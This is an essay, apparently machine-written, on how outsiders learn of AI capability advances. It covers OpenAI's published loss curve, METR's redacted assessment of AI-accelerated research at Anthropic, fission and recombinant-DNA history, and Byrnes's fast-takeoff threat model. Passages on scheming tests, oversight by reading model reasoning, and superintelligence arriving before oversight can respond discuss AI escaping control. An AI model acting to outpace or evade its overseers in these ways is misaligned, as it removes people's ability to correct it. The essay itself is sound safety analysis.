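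The loss did not fall at a steady rate in the earlier period. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5. The figure of seven therefore compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had mostly stalled.

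### What outsiders could have known earlier

Outsiders knew about one of OpenAI's internal tests long before they saw its results. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff who had built that model, quotes them saying that the company's own code was their best test set because they knew no model had trained on it. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code. Nobody else could run the test, since the code is private and OpenAI's customers use finished models, not the pretrained ones underneath.

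The company had also hinted at the advance. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. An attentive reader could have expected a jump around then. But a company's claim that its next model is a big step forward gives outsiders little evidence, and many people still thought that pretraining had reached its limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as a rare act of transparency that finally provided evidence from a closed laboratory that it had not.

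The change of slope became public about nine months after its discovery. It would probably have stayed private longer if Pachocki had not wanted other companies to adopt the same measure.

### What the record leaves out

A loss curve shows that something improved but not why. One explanation is that OpenAI fixed its engineering problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used much more computing power. gw calls this the null hypothesis, meaning the default explanation unless evidence favors a more dramatic one. Other possible causes are better training data, a new design, or AI systems that speed up the research.

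Small experiments by outsiders help only a little. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. That suggests looking at data, but their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, and the gains of 2026 may have come from somewhere else. Part of the drop could also be an artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and admits its test set is small, but he doubts that an artifact explains the curve's shape.

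Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. In the clearest example, from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3, a successor to o1, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If OpenAI had published its loss every month from 2023 to 2025, outsiders would have seen a nearly flat line while the company developed its most important new method.

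Researchers can measure the size of this blind spot for models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among such models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to models from the closed companies.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. OpenAI's loss departed sharply from its trend, while two broad indexes of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation, which METR published on December 5 as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing long answers, so a model that predicts text better but gains less from length would improve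 less on such indexes than its loss implies. Anyone watching only one measure would have missed either the reasoning models of 2024 or the pretraining gains of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Instead of publishing private evidence, a company can let independent specialists see it. Anthropic did this in 2026 to help assess whether AI was speeding up its own research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessors spent August 12 to October 29 inside the company and put in roughly as much work as 2.5 full-time employees would have. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

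METR published its findings on November 5, and AP (2026) reported them the same day. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

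Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose any removals. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Some of the redactions cover what an outsider would need to recognize a breakthrough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that METR could not publish Anthropic's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs, as distinct from better training methods. METR was also not allowed to examine how the company split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic had been similarly guarded about its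 Mythos model earlier in the year. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, and said this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

The redactions leave open whether AI is the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up. nostalgebraist suggests it may simply be the speed-up that reasoning models brought OpenAI in 2024, arriving a year later. Neither company had sped up twice, and nobody credited AI assistants with the earlier acceleration. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025 but thinks AI is mainly responsible for the faster pace now. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), a personal post by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, notes that Anthropic's redactions include the reasons for that belief. The public estimate of 1.9 is compatible with both explanations.

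Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors) that progress kept accelerating when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This weakens an alternative reading that the released models alone could support, in which progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise did not change pace. Outsiders learned of the continued acceleration only because METR had been given access.

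### Whether companies should keep such results private

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing helps competitors. With reasoning models, for example, rivals needed only months to follow o1. Pachocki accepted some of this disadvantage for OpenAI, writing that the loss record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". If an insight also makes AI more dangerous, spreading it puts the danger in more hands and gives everyone less time to prepare. Evaluators may also have to accept redactions in exchange for access, because few companies would show them their most valuable research if the evaluators were free to publish it.

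Secrecy probably delays rivals less than it delays everyone else. DeepSeek had the staff and computers to rediscover OpenAI's core ideas. Most academics, alignment researchers and officials lack those resources, so they learn about a method only when somebody publishes it, and may never learn why a model improved.

Secrecy also leaves outsiders dependent on a company's own description of its progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it suggested that the speedup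 was further below two than the private figures showed.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

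Outsiders sometimes came close to these private findings using published numbers. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa inferred from this, under standard economic assumptions, that AI tools had plausibly more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, so its pace need not have doubled too, but the estimate was a useful warning four months before METR's assessment.

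Officials have had no more access than researchers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), replying for the company on December 4, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors, if they could keep it confidential.

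Companies can also publish how much their models have improved without explaining how. On the day White refused the committee, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve, twelve days after OpenAI published its own. Mowshowitz and others had publicly urged Anthropic to follow OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that companies rarely share such data and said that the release was a response in kind to Pachocki's. A company gives up less by publishing a curve than a recipe, and alignment researchers could see from the curve that something had changed, though not what.

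## Whether alignment researchers would have time to respond

Hearing that something has changed does not by itself protect anyone. Alignment researchers who learn of a capability-defining insight still have to judge what it means, try their methods on systems built with it, repair the methods that fail and persuade companies to use the repairs. They finish in time only if:

disclosure lag + recognition lag + response time < time from the insight to its dangerous use

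Outsiders can't judge a result they haven't heard of, so the sum counts the recognition lag from when the result becomes known. A partly invented example shows how the condition works. OpenAI's reasoning method took at least 14 months to become public. Suppose the next insight takes 14 months too, alignment researchers need two months to judge it decisive, and they then need two years to test and repair their methods. These add up to 40 months. If dangerous use is six and a half years away, the researchers finish with more than three years to spare. If it is two years away, they finish 16 months late.

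Nobody knows the right side when an insight appears, and the people who have to guess often disagree. Nuclear physicists in 1939 and molecular biologists in the 1970s both faced this problem and left dated records of what they thought.

### Nuclear fission

Physicists saw the danger of nuclear fission almost as soon as they heard of it. Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Germany in December 1938, and *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes how the news reached American physicists in January 1939. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects their reactions. On the night of January 25, John Dunning of Columbia University confirmed the result and wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible. His colleague Luis Alvarez later recalled that Oppenheimer saw the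 evidence on an oscilloscope a few hours afterwards and was soon talking about bombs. By February 11, a popular science magazine had mentioned explosives.

They were much less sure how long a bomb would take. In April, Bohr told colleagues that separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 would take the entire effort of a country, so nobody would do it. Many nuclear physicists thought that if anyone ever built such a weapon, it would be the next generation. Bohr was roughly right about the effort, since the American project cost two billion dollars, but he did not foresee that a country would make that effort.

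Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes his attempts to organize secrecy among physicists as early as 1935. Szilard warned then that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". When he raised secrecy again in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

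The attempt at secrecy failed largely because of poor communication. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, and promised a cable if American physicists agreed to hold back results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard's group then proposed that physicists send papers to journals to establish who was first, but delay publication. Bohr, leading British physicists and the editor of the main American journal agreed.

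The French replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission. That report concerned a minor side effect that could not sustain a chain reaction. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep such a pact, and they feared losing credit and funding if they were the only ones to keep it. On April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Within a week German scientists had written to their government and army, German officials had held a conference, and Britain had started trying to secure uranium.

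Szilard also drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed and dated August 2. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the go-between, the economist Alexander Sachs, feared that Roosevelt would overlook the letter, so he waited to meet him in person on October 11. Roosevelt wrote to Einstein on October 19 that he had set up a committee, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. The military gave the work $6,000 in early 1940, and the committee did little. According to the Nuclear Museum, the work officially shifted from research to development in 1941.

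| Step | Date | Months after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| American physicists learn of fission and some foresee a bomb | January 1939 | 1 |
| The first attempt at secrecy fails | April 1939 | 4 |
| Roosevelt receives the warning | October 1939 | 10 |
| American physicists begin withholding fission papers systematically | June 1940 | 18 |
| First test of an atomic bomb | July 1945 | 79 |

The secrecy of 1940 came late but still had some effect. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but his department persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war, but this is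 uncertain because the German program also had little government support.

Whether the physicists had enough time depends on what they needed it for. Szilard's first aim was to keep Germany from being the only country with the bomb, and 79 months were enough for that. By 1945 he wanted to stop the United States from using it, but he was too late. The Nuclear Museum reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held Szilard's petition against its use until August. An official then filed it as secret, and President Truman never saw it. Szilard had recognized the danger more than six years earlier, but he no longer had any control over the people who could act on it.

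### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. The warning about its hazards came before they had done it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that in the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumor virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Berg also lectured in Sicily that summer, where about eighty people discussed the hazards informally until midnight.

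Berg's laboratory joined the virus's DNA to bacterial DNA in October 1971. That winter he decided not to put the combined DNA into any living cell. He could stop the work quickly because he ran the laboratory and few others could do the experiment then.

In March 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, at other California laboratories, got recombinant DNA to multiply inside bacteria. Boyer announced it in June at a conference of about 140 biologists. Time's *DOOMSDAY* described them as "electrified". The biologists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. Berg convened a panel in April 1974, and on July 26 its members published a letter asking scientists to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess them. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies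 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, 23 months after Cohen and Boyer's experiment. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The rules matched each kind of experiment to a level of protection. The riskiest experiments required airlocks and a shower before leaving, and some required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

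The biologists had advantages that AI researchers may not have. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Berg (2004) adds in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before any entrenched opposition formed. He doubts that the same approach would work where people have strong economic interests or deep moral disagreements. Even in the 1970s, commercial interests were growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. After Asilomar, a team in San Francisco broke the new rules while racing to clone the gene for insulin.

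The researchers who paused also lost credit to others. Mertz had found an easy way to join DNA molecules in 1972 but gave up cloning. Cohen and Boyer built on her method and received the patents. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with them to clone frog DNA, and Berg learned of this only after they had finished. He was upset because his group had lost its claim to be first.

The Asilomar conference covered accidents but not weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, who had helped show how DNA copies itself and now campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. Berg defends the omission by saying that such uses were still far in the future, but in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a weapons program that would use genetic engineering.

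The accidents that biologists feared never happened. Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on a pause and on rules within about two years, but because the experiments turned out to pose hardly any danger, it is weak evidence that scientists could have contained a serious one in that time.

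### What alignment researchers wrote at the time

Alignment researchers raised no comparable alarm about the transformer. The paper introducing it went online on June 12, 2017. The same day, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind posted a paper on training AI with human feedback, which they had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Neither paper mentions the other, though companies later combined the two ideas to make chatbots. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms came out four months later and does not mention the transformer. That autumn he wrote about AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained to play Go without any human games, as evidence of how AI might develop.

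Some people who worked on safety were much closer to the transformer. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team, helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In September 2019, Christiano and others at OpenAI applied the human feedback method to GPT-2, 27 months after the transformer and human feedback papers had appeared on the same day.

Writers close to the alignment community noticed GPT-2 quickly. OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. On March 10, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the model, the blog Interweave Consulting (2019) reported that Scott Alexander had written a series of posts arguing that GPT-2 was a significant step toward AGI because intelligence consists of predicting things.

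Opinion on GPT-3 was split. OpenAI posted the paper on May 28, 2020, and a day later nostalgebraist wrote a LessWrong post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". In *May 2020 News*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) covered the model's rapid gains from scaling and their implications. Two years later Gwern recalled that the paper had met "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that within half a year researchers were explaining that they had predicted it all along. Gwern had won the argument by then, which may have biased the recollection, but nostalgebraist's title confirms that at least one careful reader was unimpressed.

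Gwern also complained that AI researchers had no coherent idea which achievements should cause alarm. Their later arguments support this. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a comment thread under the published debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, one commenter thought GPT-3 fit the gradualist forecast. Another replied that the continuing trend had shocked nearly everyone who had written off scaling. The two agreed on the facts about a model that everyone could study, but disagreed about whether it had been a surprise.

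Some researchers moved on to practical implications within months. In July 2020, Andy Jones asked on LessWrong whether companies could suddenly afford models a hundred times as expensive as GPT-3. leogao (2021) discussed what such models meant for safety at greater length in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, published on June 2.

Alignment researchers were better prepared for reasoning models. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing AI systems by reading the reasoning they write out. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, its safety report already included tests for signs of scheming by Apollo Research, an outside group. In July 2025, ten months after the release and about twenty months after the press first reported on Q*, researchers from several companies and institutes jointly urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

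Even allowing for hindsight bias in which posts people remember, alignment researchers responded fastest to reasoning models, which raised a question they had already studied. They missed the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 as a better way to translate sentences.

### How much time the next insight would leave

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, thinks a future insight could leave alignment researchers almost no time to respond. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI than today's language models, one whose learning algorithm resembles the brain's. He estimates that getting from such a system's first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI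 research.

Byrnes's main argument is that the human brain already shows such an algorithm is possible. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the genome that specifies the brain is fairly small. He also points to the small genetic step from chimpanzees to humans, the counterexample that Christiano tried to answer. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

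He then argues that most of the work on a brain-like system would come before its results impressed anyone. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also limits them. A brain-like system would instead have to learn almost everything for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from doing anything useful. Once it could do useful work, developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

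Byrnes expects this last stretch to take at most two years, and possibly no time if a single training run covers it. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, using about a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people could then train one, and the system might become superintelligent before it reached the public. He expects the new approach to arrive in 5 to 25 years.

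A long reply under the essay disputes nearly every step of its argument. Like Christiano, the critic expects weaker versions first, and adds that developers would combine them with language models, so existing trends would shift instead of being suddenly overtaken. The critic argues that language models also took years of work, even though their simple core can be explained in about 30 pages. The critic adds that developers could give a brain-like system human text to imitate, which would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability.

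The two also interpret the game-playing evidence differently. The critic estimates that AlphaZero-style programs needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations (a measure of how far players differ from the average). The critic expects general AI at the level of top experts to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same gain would take about 38,000 times as much computing power (10^(5.5/1.2)).

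Byrnes asks anyone who expects slow progress to name what would hold the system back. The critic answers that the first brain-like systems might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that improving them would take time. In that case, a company with huge data centers would build them first. The critic expects someone to automate much of AI research with such systems more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

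Events since 2025 have weakened one part of Byrnes's case. He expected language models to remain ordinary productivity tools, like programming software, rather than become independent researchers. He also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that money and fame had failed to solve, and suggested its proof might be elegant. A language model has since helped find a very long proof. This is evidence against his forecast for language models, but weak evidence about brain-like ones. He had also argued that his worry about what came next would remain even if language models discovered the new approach.

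His short timetable is more plausible than it would have been for earlier breakthroughs, because data centers, trained engineers and eager investors are already in place. Backpropagation was held back for decades by a lack of data and fast processors. Thirty person-years still seems low, since it assumes that the first impressive system would have no serious weakness left to fix. But a company with 300 suitable researchers could in principle do ten times that much work in a year.

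### What researchers could rely on

Alignment researchers could learn of the danger sooner by trying to spot the insight itself, monitoring trends or relying on company thresholds. They could also push for limits on research, which would delay the danger, or do safety work in advance, which would shorten the time they need to respond.

Insights are hard to spot because people inside companies often aren't allowed to discuss what they see, and people outside have to pick them out from many false alarms. Byrnes thinks most researchers aren't even looking for them. When he opened the Alignment Forum in 2025, he scrolled past 20 posts before finding one that did not assume today's language models would lead to superintelligence.

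Monitoring trends doesn't require choosing the right paper, but it is slow. Confirming the speed-up after o1 took a long time. If the critic is right, a new approach would first appear as a bend in these trends, which might give enough warning, but if Byrnes is right, it would look unimpressive on every test until it was nearly finished.

Company thresholds commit a developer to act when its AI reaches a stated level. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Szilard would have called this conservative, because the company did not wait for proof. Waiting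 for observed effects would have used up time that the response might need.

That threshold still has serious limits. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold, and it redacted much of the key evidence in METR's outside assessment. The threshold measures the pace of research, so it would not detect a new design that defeated existing safety methods without speeding up research. It also doesn't bind rivals or a small group of the kind Byrnes expects. And declaring that the threshold has been met protects people only if the company acts differently as a result.

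Limits on research work best when few people can do the dangerous work and one body can enforce the rules. In 1976 the NIH could enforce its rules through its grants. In 1939 Szilard could rely only on persuasion, and he failed when a single laboratory refused. Governments could plausibly limit training runs that need enormous data centers, since few companies can afford them. Byrnes thinks that limits on the small experiments he worries about are hopeless. He cites an algorithm that spread despite US export restrictions, which courts struck down. He adds that many researchers looking for alternatives to language models present their work as safer, so a campaign against language models could help them. Limits can also hurt those who comply, as Berg's group found.

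Only safety work done in advance can help if nobody recognizes the insight in time. Human feedback and the reading of models' reasoning came before the systems that made them important. Byrnes wants more such work now, especially on brain-like AI, because people can already study brains. He doubts that researchers could wait for the new systems to help them. He argues that by the time such an AI could do useful alignment research, it could more easily invent superintelligence.

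Work done in advance can prepare researchers for the wrong system. Training on human feedback carried over from Atari games to language models, but reading a model's reasoning would be useless for a system that doesn't write any. Researchers can lower that risk by preparing for several possible designs, though each then gets less attention. Szilard spent years on beryllium and indium, neither of which can sustain a chain reaction, and in the last days of 1938 he asked the British navy to withdraw his secret patent. A month later, after hearing that uranium could split, he cabled to cancel the request. His earlier work had not led him to expect this, but he already knew which measurement mattered and had a plan for keeping it secret.
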